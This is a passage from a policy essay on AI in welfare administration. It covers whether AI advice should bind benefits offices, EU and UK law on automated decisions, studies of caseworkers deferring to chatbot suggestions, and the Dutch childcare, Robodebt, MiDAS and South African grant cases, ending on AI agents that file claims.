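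People who want AI to explain the rules and humans to decide cases have a more basic objection. If the assistant's "yes" obliges the DWP to pay, the assistant has decided Ruth's legal entitlement without any official considering her case. The government would need legal authority for such automated decisions, and it would have introduced them through a help service without openly choosing to. If the answer were binding only when the facts she gave were true, an official could still check those facts, as with a private letter ruling, but the assistant would have decided how the law applies to them.

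Penalty relief avoids this objection. The official applies the law as it stands, and Ruth owes whatever the law requires. Her reliance on the assistant's answer affects only whether the authority treats her as at fault, which an official can decide from the transcript. The answer is evidence about her conduct and gives her no right to the benefit. Penalty relief is therefore hard to oppose, even for someone who thinks an explanation should never bind anyone. However, it spares Ruth only the penalty, and she still bears the loss caused by the wrong answer.

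Backdating can provide more relief without making the answer binding. Under the American Social Security rule, an official still decides whether the widow qualifies, and the wrong advice changes only the date of her application. A legislature could extend that rule to official assistants by covering wrong information from any system the government operates and accepting a saved transcript as proof. Ruth would then have a remedy for a wrong "no", but she would first have to discover that it was wrong.

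## Whether an official who signs an AI recommendation has decided

Officials, like claimants, may rely on a wrong AI answer. Suppose a system reads Ruth's claim and recommends a refusal, and an official signs the recommendation. Ruth couldn't tell from the letter she gets whether the official spent ten minutes on her payslips or ten seconds on the recommendation.

### When a score counts as the decision

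Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. National laws that let benefits and tax offices automate decisions rely on the last exception.

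A simple way to evade the word "solely" is to have someone click "confirm". European data protection regulators rejected this in guidance from 2018, writing that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber pointed to staff who reviewed the cases, but the court thought their part was little more than symbolic.

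The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after seeing her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency explained its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision.

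The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty to do so.

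The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office in the EU. If a system scored claims like Ruth's and officials refused nearly everyone with a low score, the decision would arguably have been made when the system produced the score. But "draws strongly" is a matter of degree, and the Court set no threshold. It's also hard to tell strong influence from good advice, since officials who checked each case properly would still agree with an excellent system almost every time.

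### Benefits systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, depends much less on who made the decision. It treats a system as high-risk if a public authority is meant to use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This includes a system that only recommends a refusal. The developer must test and document the system, and the authority must assign people with the right training and powers to oversee it. These overseers must be able to override the system and be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Someone harmed by the resulting decision can ask what part the system played.

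The Act exempts systems that don't materially influence the outcome, such as those that do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. Software that sorts Ruth's documents by date would probably qualify. A tool that summarises her claim is harder to classify, because it prepares for the official's assessment but also selects what the official reads first. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their finances, health or behaviour. A system that assessed Ruth's earnings and recommended an outcome would very likely be profiling her.

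These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027. Authorities that already use such a system have until August 2030. For now, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment are the main law on this question in Europe.

### An American rule about who decides

For food assistance in the United States, a federal rule reserves eligibility decisions for merit staff. *Due Process on Hold* notes that the rule covers even call-centre workers if they are involved in the eligibility process. This prevents a state from handing the decision to a vendor's software. But the rule concerns only employment status, and a civil servant who accepted every recommendation unread would still satisfy it, so compliance doesn't show whether anyone considered the case.

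Missouri shows how little the requirement for merit staff can guarantee. Applicants there had to complete an interview, usually by phone, and some called ten or twenty times without getting through. The state had 200 to 300 staff for all kinds of calls and estimated that it needed more than 400 for interviews alone. In one month of 2023, about half of the refusals were for missed interviews, regardless of whether the person qualified. A federal court found that the state had violated due process. The requirement was in force throughout, and it may have made things worse because it makes call centres harder to staff.

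### The gap in the British safeguards

New EU judgments such as SCHUFA no longer bind Britain. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but a sensible reading is that a person must have taken part with the authority, information and time to reach a different result from the machine's. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under Article 22C, people subject to significant automated decisions must receive information about them and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the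 result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, although government departments are among the bodies that must meet the test.

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out a gap in this scheme. (Aziz Huq, who argues for well-calibrated machine decisions, is a different scholar.) The safeguards in Article 22C no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI recommendation materially influenced the outcome. The DWP would have to give Ruth information about the decision under Article 22C if a computer refused her on its own, but not if an official considered the computer's recommendation for a few minutes and agreed, although the same mistake about her neighbour's £20 might explain both refusals.

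A defender could fairly say that this is how the law should work for human intervention, because the safeguards exist to get Ruth a human and she has already had one. But it is a poor defence of how the law handles information, because Ruth can't argue that a system overlooked the £20 if she doesn't know there was a system. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, reports that people are often unaware when AI affects them, and calls the law "patchy and confused".

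### The duty to inquire

Samiul Huq thinks an older rule of public law can fill part of the gap. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with schools open to everyone. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the next school year while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought this was unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

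Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not informed himself properly because he hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Samiul Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, this duty should cover the system as well as the facts of the case. An authority would need to know whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, and the more it relies on the system, the more it would need to know. If the DWP followed recommendations on Carer's Allowance without checking how the system treats fluctuating earnings, Ruth could argue that it lacked information it needed.

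The argument has limits, most of which Samiul Huq sets out himself. The authority mainly decides for itself what to investigate. In a 2014 case about the remains of King Richard III, the High Court explained that an authority doesn't break the duty just because further inquiries would have been sensible. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew, and the missing information must be so central that its absence makes the decision irrational. Paul Craig, who writes a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard can cover AI systems, because information about a system becomes central once an authority depends on it. He can also cite a 2019 ruling that good information matters more when the authority has wide discretion.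 That ruling would help Ruth more with averaging than with a simple sum.

An authority could probably meet this duty once for all its cases. The DWP might commission an excellent evaluation of the system, show it to a court, and still have officials who sign refusals without opening the file. The duty is more useful against departments that haven't done the evaluation. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the Home Office, the British interior ministry, over two AI tools, one that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches and summarises policy information. According to the opinion, there was no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or whether they discriminate.

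### What caseworkers did with wrong suggestions

Legal tests of human involvement assume that people with enough authority and time can tell good recommendations from bad ones. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the randomised trial of chatbot help for caseworkers cited in *Due Process on Hold*. The participants were 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, with about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules without looking anything up.

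A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion beside each question, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared the suggestions beforehand, and auditors who knew the rules had verified the correct answers. This let the researchers set the suggestions' accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

The suggestions helped overall. The control group got 49% of the questions right, compared with 57% for people with the least accurate chatbots and 76% for those with the most accurate. These averages don't show the effect of wrong suggestions, so the researchers also looked at 35 questions for which at least some people saw one. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how often a chatbot would have to be right to leave caseworkers no worse off than without it.

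| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Even a poor chatbot helps people on hard questions, because they do so badly alone. On easy questions, a chatbot must be right more than 80% of the time to avoid making people less accurate. That figure is rough, because the study had only four easy questions, but it matters for benefits offices, where experienced officials presumably find many routine claims easy. A real chatbot that the researchers tested on the study's questions got 85% right, and would probably do better on the easy ones alone.

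The caseworkers couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and the rate of agreement didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Even with a perfect chatbot, they got only 65% of the hard questions right, when copying its answers would have got them all right. Gosciak and colleagues call this an underreliance plateau.

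The caseworkers often followed the machine's recommendations and sometimes rejected them, but they were poor at judging when to do which. A law requiring that they have the power to disagree wouldn't have changed much, because they already had it.

The participants don't decide claims. They help applicants with a dozen or more programmes, so an official who handles only food assistance should know its rules better and might resist more bad suggestions. Officials at work can also look things up, but they have queues, and an AI mistake in a real case might come with a more convincing explanation. Over a third of the participants failed an attention check, which the researchers thought was probably realistic for people with competing demands on them.

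Officials might also stop using the tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation covering a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles and a randomised trial, found that use tended to decline over time.

### Whether people defer to machines in particular

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people were more willing to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In three experiments in the Netherlands, people made hypothetical personnel decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers found no sign of automation bias among 605 people in the first experiment, 904 in the second or 1,345 civil servants in the third.

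This suggests that officials aren't especially swayed by computers, which is somewhat reassuring, but they might still accept poor advice from computers and colleagues alike. If so, replacing a senior colleague's recommendation with a machine's could leave the official's behaviour much the same but repeat the same mistakes across many more claims.

In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. If benefits officials did the same, the human check would be weakest for the claimants who most need it, because an official might accept a recommendation to refuse someone from a negatively stereotyped group but examine the same recommendation carefully for someone else.

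The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but it would mean the result could change as memory of the scandal fades.

Studies in other fields also find that people accept many wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbot advice with ASHAs, community health workers in India. On questions with little ambiguity, the workers followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones. A friendly tone seemed to speed up agreement, while a formal, official one made at least one worker slow down and compare. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, though trust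 helped when it was right. Training officials to trust AI more or less is therefore not enough, because they need some way to tell which answers are wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The scandal that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc mention is the best-known case in which officials had the last word and people were still badly harmed. From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare allowance, and sent the riskiest to officials for manual review. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials didn't learn why an application had scored highly, so they had to look for something wrong without knowing whether the suspicion had any basis.

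The officials then applied the law harshly. A parent who couldn't prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance, and some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

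The model was only one cause of the affair. Human investigators also treated whole groups of parents as suspects for using the same childminding agency, and it was people who adopted the all-or-nothing approach. A careful official with a better selection model would still have had to apply a cruel rule. But the affair is strong evidence that a human signature doesn't necessarily protect people. The officials had authority, and probably some time, but they lacked information about the score, and their instructions left them little freedom to be reasonable.

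### Why a duty of oversight can make things worse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting the algorithm's errors. He argues that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty tools, because an agency can point to the human as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong.

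Green argues that human oversight can be worse than useless, because an agency might accept a weak system only because an official will sign its recommendations, when it might have rejected the same system if it had to let the system decide alone. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify an algorithm before using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review both the justification and the evidence.

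Some people would defend the signature even if nobody thinks hard before giving it. The 2025 article *reason giving without reasoners*, on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, cites law professor Adam Samaha's justifications for rubber-stamping, such as getting decent decisions at a tolerable cost when officials have too much work. A supervisor who approves a trusted colleague's drafts does something similar. This is reasonable if someone has confirmed that the draft's author is reliable. But it is then an argument for automated decisions, and an authority that relies on it should make that argument openly, accept the safeguards that go with automation, and not count the signature as human judgement.

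Green's objection is strongest where nobody has tested whether the human reviewer catches the AI's errors. The caseworker trial gives some support to both sides. People given good suggestions did much better than people working alone, but they didn't reliably catch bad suggestions. An agency could fairly describe such a tool as help for its staff, but it couldn't fairly claim that staff review protects against the tool's errors.

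### The test on Universal Credit

The British government is now making a promise of this kind about Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to pick out claims for review, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. The department says that AI will only help to select cases and that staff will make all decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

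The statement is probably accurate about determinations, since the model won't stop anyone's money. But selecting a claimant for review has consequences of its own, since the claimant has to respond even if the review finds nothing wrong. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports a disabled woman's account that repeated reviews destroyed her life, although the department knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account is evidence about the effect of being reviewed, but it doesn't connect the model with her case. Still, if a model kept selecting the same person, a correct human decision at the end of each review wouldn't undo the harm.

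The model could also affect the decision itself, because an official who opens a case that a model picked may expect to find an error. Most of the evidence needed to tell whether this happens is missing. In October 2026 an MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that the department doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the rates. Because of the word "directly", the answer doesn't rule out a model that selects claims for review, after which staff may suspect fraud.

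### Signs that an official really decided

An authority that wants to show that its officials decide could publish evidence of how they behave. Four kinds of evidence would be fairly easy to collect, but each can mislead when used alone.

Time per case is the simplest measure. If an official signs Ruth's refusal faster than anyone could read her form, nobody considered it. A longer time doesn't prove that someone did, because an official can leave a file open and do something else. In the caseworker trial, the typical time per question was 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, even though the suggestions changed many answers. A department should therefore treat time as a minimum condition, and should also compare it with the workload. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming 'vulnerable' claimants* (2026) links understaffing to inappropriate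 sanctions and poor support. A union has an interest in arguing for more staff, but an official with twice as many cases has less time for each.

Override rates show how often officials depart from the recommendation, but not whether they were right to. A rate near zero could mean that officials sign without checking or that the system is very good. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two teams each override 50, a rate of 5%. The first team overrides 45 wrong recommendations and 5 right ones, which leaves 60 errors. The second overrides only 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones, which leaves 140 errors, 40 more than if it had signed everything.

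The DWP hasn't published even the overall rate at which its agents agree with a model it has used since 2021. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes the model, which looks for false claims for advance payments of Universal Credit. The DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that, over three years, agents had reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests the model identified as high-risk, which directly saved less than £5 million. Judging the agents' part also requires the number of flagged requests they approved. The 7,000 rejections would mean agents agreed with the model almost nine times in ten if it flagged 8,000 requests, but only one time in ten if it flagged 70,000. The department should also break these figures down by group, since an overall rate wouldn't show selective adherence.

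An official needs access to the file because some mistakes can be found only by reading the original documents. If a summary of Ruth's claim leaves out the £20 she pays her neighbour, an official could read the whole summary carefully and still refuse her. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in most of the UK, has begun adding AI summaries to the referrals its caseworkers read. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, found this in a transparency record and reports that the service handles about 1,200 cases a month this way, with no published accuracy figure. A log could record whether the caseworker opened the underlying evidence before reading the summary, after reading it, or not at all.

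The official also needs to see why the system reached its result, which the Dutch officials couldn't. One promising approach is to show the official the case for each outcome. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), when a language model's guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who didn't. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and there was no evidence that people working with the model did better than the model alone, so an authority would have to test the approach on its own staff.

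The most direct way to check whether officials are deciding is to include some recommendations the authority knows are wrong and count how many the officials catch. The authority would use closed or invented cases so that no claimant suffers. Airports test security staff in a similar way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If officials caught 40 out of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between about 70% and 90%, which is precise enough to distinguish them from a team that signs everything. The authority should also include correct recommendations, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

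Planted errors also have a weakness, because it is easy to invent obvious ones. An official who notices that £214 minus £6 isn't £308 might never question a correct calculation based on the wrong rule. The test should copy mistakes that the system makes, and include wrong awards as well as wrong refusals. For Carer's Allowance, a good planted error would be a refusal based on a single busy week. The arithmetic would be correct, and the official could catch the mistake only by looking at the other four weeks and remembering the power to average.

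## Whether people can get a wrong decision overturned

If the official misses the mistake, the DWP refuses Ruth because of one busy week, and she is the only person left who might object. Supporters of human decisions and supporters of automated ones both rely on her to object, because both treat reviews and appeals as the remedy for errors. Besides a legal right to appeal, she needs contestability, the practical ability to learn of a decision, understand its grounds, challenge it and get it corrected.

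### Six steps from refusal to correction

| Step | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Notice | The refusal reaches her while she still has time to challenge it |
| Reasons | The letter shows that the DWP counted a single week at £234 |
| Access to the evidence | She can see the figures the DWP used and add her other payslips |
| An affordable route | Asking for a review costs her little time or money, and somebody responds |
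| A reviewer free to differ | The person who looks again can average her earnings |
| Correction for others | The DWP looks for other carers it refused for the same reason |

A person has to get past all of the first five steps to win. If 90% of the people who reached each step got past it, only about 59% would get past all five.

Several laws give people a right to contest automated decisions. The GDPR does so for some of these decisions, and Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review. American proposals have more often relied on audits and impact assessments of whole systems. A legislature that wants an individual right can specify details such as deadlines and what a notice must contain, or it can require a fair procedure and let courts decide what that means. Detailed rules are easier to use without a lawyer, but an authority could follow all of them and still conduct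 a useless review.

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends letting people present legally relevant facts that an automated system left out.

### Accusations that people didn't see

Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, didn't reliably notify people accused of fraud. From 2013 to 2015, it compared what claimants had reported with other records, such as those from employers, and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent people a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. They had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute.

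The system was wrong 93% of the time, so almost all of the nearly 40,000 people it accused would have had a good case if they had appealed in time. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the people affected could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

American due process requires notice "reasonably calculated" to inform the people concerned. CISAC's *Challenging the Machine* describes this standard as especially relevant to complex AI systems. A message sent to an abandoned account doesn't meet the standard in any useful sense. Such a message also makes the system look better than it is, because an agency that counts appeals can mistake people who never saw the accusation for people who accepted it.

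### A phone line that nobody answers

In Missouri, people knew they had to complete an interview for food assistance, but many couldn't get through to anyone. *Due Process on Hold* uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to explain why the backlog was so hard to clear.

People who need food assistance have nowhere else to go, so if they hang up before anyone answers, they call again later that day or the following week and add to the queue then. Erlang-A, a standard formula for staffing call centres, assumes that callers who hang up don't call back, which may be true of someone ordering a pizza. People who do get through may also have to call again with more documents, and everyone who receives the benefit needs another interview to renew it.

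The researchers used court records from four call centres to fit a model that includes these repeat calls. One centre typically had 52 staff, who spent about 22 minutes on each call. In a nine-hour day they could answer at most about 1,280 calls, but the centre received around 2,930. Only about 620 of those came from people newly seeking benefits, according to the model. Callers who reached someone had typically waited almost two hours. Under the standard formula, 125 staff would bring the average wait below one minute, but the model with repeat calls gave 194.

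Renewals use up much of a call centre's interview capacity. Suppose the average household needs four successful interviews, one to join the programme and three to renew. A centre that completes 400 successful interviews a day can then take on only 100 new households a day in the long run. If 150 apply each day, 50 of them will eventually give up, however often they redial.

A state can therefore reduce refusals without relying entirely on recruitment. Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff. By the model's estimate, 50 would be enough if the state also halved the length of each call. Less frequent renewals would help too. These figures are rough because the records don't show who called back, so the researchers had to try a range of assumptions. At the 52-person centre, the model's estimate of the wait for answered calls was typically off by 27 minutes.

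Whether these people got food assistance from Missouri depended partly on when they happened to call. No rule told the state to refuse them, so an audit of its eligibility rules wouldn't have found the problem. A right to human intervention, such as the one in Britain's Article 22C, could fail in the same way if a department doesn't employ enough people to provide it.

### An appeal that repeats the same check

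South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have little or no income. The social security agency checks applicants against government databases and asks banks how much money each applicant received. Anyone with more than R624 in a month is over the income limit.

Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to buy school shoes for his children. The automated bank check detects only that R700 arrived, so the agency rejects her application. She can appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations don't let her submit evidence that she didn't provide with the application. The appeal tribunal's members could understand why she received the money, but they aren't allowed to consider her explanation.

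The High Court held much of this arrangement unconstitutional in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the court struck down the database checks, the bank checks, the online-only applications and the ban on new evidence. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government argued that applicants could update their own details, but the judge called it "absurd" to make poor people maintain the government's records. He agreed that a scheme this large needs protection against fraud, but concluded that the state was using these checks to keep eligible people out and save money.

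The number of people wrongly refused is uncertain. The applicants cited a 2021 report that used outdated employment data to estimate that 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million of 13 million, were wrongly rejected. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall from 16 million recipients to 5.6 million in 2022 to the digital process. But automation can't account for the whole fall, because the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 that April.

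The government appealed, and *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) describes the hearing on 25 August 2026. The state's lawyer said that the online system reaches 15 million people a month and that staff could never replace it. Counsel for the applicants said that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, which "ought to be a massive red flag". This refusal rate is poor evidence that most appeals are weak, because a tribunal that can't receive new evidence will mostly confirm the original result.

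According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government warned that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Most of the dispute is about money, but the government had already conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant.

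### Successful challenges that changed nothing for others

People in Australia won challenges to debts raised under Robodebt, an automated debt recovery scheme that the government ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The scheme took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The tax records showed A$26,000, which the system averaged to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person had correctly reported no income while unemployed, but appeared to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. Anyone who couldn't explain the difference got a debt. Averaging could help Ruth because British regulations allow it, but Australian law required the government to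 use what people actually received in each fortnight.

The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest compensation. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It kept claiming debts despite legal advice that it couldn't base them on averaging alone and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected the method. A tribunal decision settled only the individual's case, so the department could lose, cancel that person's debt and keep using the same calculation for everyone else.

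The compensation came late. A first settlement in 2021 provided A$112 million, but a public inquiry then uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, and The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. Many can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence of greater losses. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. Some people died after the government pursued them for a debt and won't receive any compensation, but the new settlement allows claims from those close to them who became mentally ill as a result.

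A government could prevent much of this by requiring a department that loses a case on a general point either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. The DWP's reassessment of Carer's Allowance cases is a late example of the second option.

### Better decisions or better appeals

To see how much appeals can correct, suppose a department refuses 100,000 people, and 60% of those who challenge a wrong refusal succeed.

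| Refusals that are wrong | Wrong refusals challenged | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (10,000) | 20% (2,000) | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| 5% (5,000) | 20% (1,000) | 600 | 4,400 |
| 10% (10,000) | 10% (1,000) | 600 | 9,400 |
| 10% (10,000) | 40% (4,000) | 2,400 | 7,600 |

Halving the error rate leaves 4,400 errors, while doubling the challenge rate leaves 7,600. To reach 4,400 through appeals alone, about 93% of people with wrong refusals would have to challenge them. Even if every challenge succeeded, 56% would still have to do so.

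The South African figures are worse. If the agency reaches 15 million people a month and pays about 8.5 million, it refuses roughly 6.5 million, so a million appeals would be about 15% of refusals. Every 100,000 refusals would lead to about 15,000 appeals and 150 successes. If 10% of the refusals were wrong, at least 9,850 wrong refusals would remain in place. These are lawyers' round numbers, but the share of people who appeal isn't far below the 20% in the example, so the main problem is that only about 1% of appeals succeed.

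The accuracy of first decisions therefore usually matters more than the right to appeal. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of American disability benefits whom *Due Process on Hold* cites, similarly argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors and that the agency should continuously monitor and manage the quality of its decisions. This supports testing systems before they decide anything, whether or not an official signs the result.

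But the calculation treats each error as separate. If 10,000 carers were refused because of the same faulty line of code, one successful appeal could correct all their cases, provided the department applied the ruling to everyone. Appeals would then be far more valuable than the table shows. They can also reveal problems no one had thought to measure, as disputes over carers' debts did with the DWP's guidance on averaging.

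The table doesn't account for delay either. A carer who wins her appeal after a year counts as a corrected error, although she has gone without about £4,500 and may have given up her job or borrowed money. Better first decisions avoid that harm, which even a perfect appeal can't fully undo. The calculation also omits people who ruled themselves out and never applied, since they have no decision to appeal.

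### If AI helped people appeal

If Ruth photographed her refusal letter, a language model could explain which figure put her over the limit, warn her that she has a month to ask for reconsideration, and list the payslips she needs. It could then draft a short request that mentions the neighbour's £20 and asks the official to consider averaging. That is much less daunting than a blank form, and the Pennsylvania experiment suggests that practical help gets more people through a procedure than information alone.

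Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. The extra work may not come from more people challenging wrong refusals, since AI also makes it easier to write hopeless or very long appeals. Challenge rates would plausibly rise, but nobody seems to have measured by how much, or for whom.

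Tribunals' workload depends heavily on who the new appellants are. Suppose that 10,000 of the same 100,000 refusals are wrong, and that people challenge 20% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones. For simplicity, suppose also that 60% of challenges to wrong refusals succeed and that no challenges to correct ones do.

| Situation | Challenges to wrong refusals | Challenges to correct refusals | Total | Errors corrected |
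|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 2,000 | 4,500 | 6,500 | 1,200 |
| AI doubles all challenges | 4,000 | 9,000 | 13,000 | 2,400 |
| AI doubles only the good ones | 4,000 | 4,500 | 8,500 | 2,400 |

If all of these cases reached a tribunal whose judges each heard six a day for 200 days a year, doubling the number of challenges would require five or six more judges, or about two if only the good challenges doubled. If all challenges doubled and no judges were added, a tribunal that could handle 6,500 cases a year would add a year's work to its backlog every year, and people with good cases would wait alongside everyone else. In Britain, the extra challenges would reach the DWP first, as requests for mandatory reconsideration.

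An assistant could reduce the number of weak challenges by explaining clearly why a refusal was correct. But if the assistant is wrong, it will discourage someone from making a good appeal, much as a wrong "no" can stop someone from claiming. Ruth might hesitate to take that advice from an assistant run by the government that has just refused her. An independent charity would be a better provider, but its drafting tool would need the reasons and evidence behind the decision, because it couldn't work out from a one-line refusal which week's wages the DWP used.

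More appeals would also do little good if the later steps in the process still didn't work. In South Africa, even a well-written letter about the school shoes would have gone to a tribunal that couldn't consider it. In Australia, more people might have escaped their own debts while the department kept pursuing the rest.

Departments could use AI too, to find appeals that raise the same problem. If 300 carers complained that the DWP had refused them because of a single busy week, a system could group their cases and alert a senior official. The official could then settle how averaging should work and reopen similar refusals, including those of carers who never appealed.

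## Whether the division survives AI that fills in and files claims

Software that can draft an appeal for Ruth can also draft her original claim, and an AI agent could submit it for her. An agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary words and carries out the steps, such as opening a website, filling in a form and submitting it. The American government has promised to let people apply for things through its assistant, and the British government is experimenting with the same idea.

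### What filing changes

If GOV.UK Chat gives Ruth a poor answer, she can ignore it and her legal position stays the same. Filing a claim changes that position before an official decides anything, because it affects when her payments can start and commits her to the statements in the claim. She can also lose backdated payments if the claim doesn't include a request for them.

An official still decides the claim, so the promise that humans make the decisions is kept. But the official works from a form the software filled in. If the form doesn't mention Ruth's busy weeks, the official has no reason to consider averaging her pay.

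The law also treats filing as the claimant's own act. The safeguards for automated decisions apply to an organisation's decisions about a person, so they probably don't cover an assistant that fills in a form for her, even if it chose every answer.

### What governments have built so far

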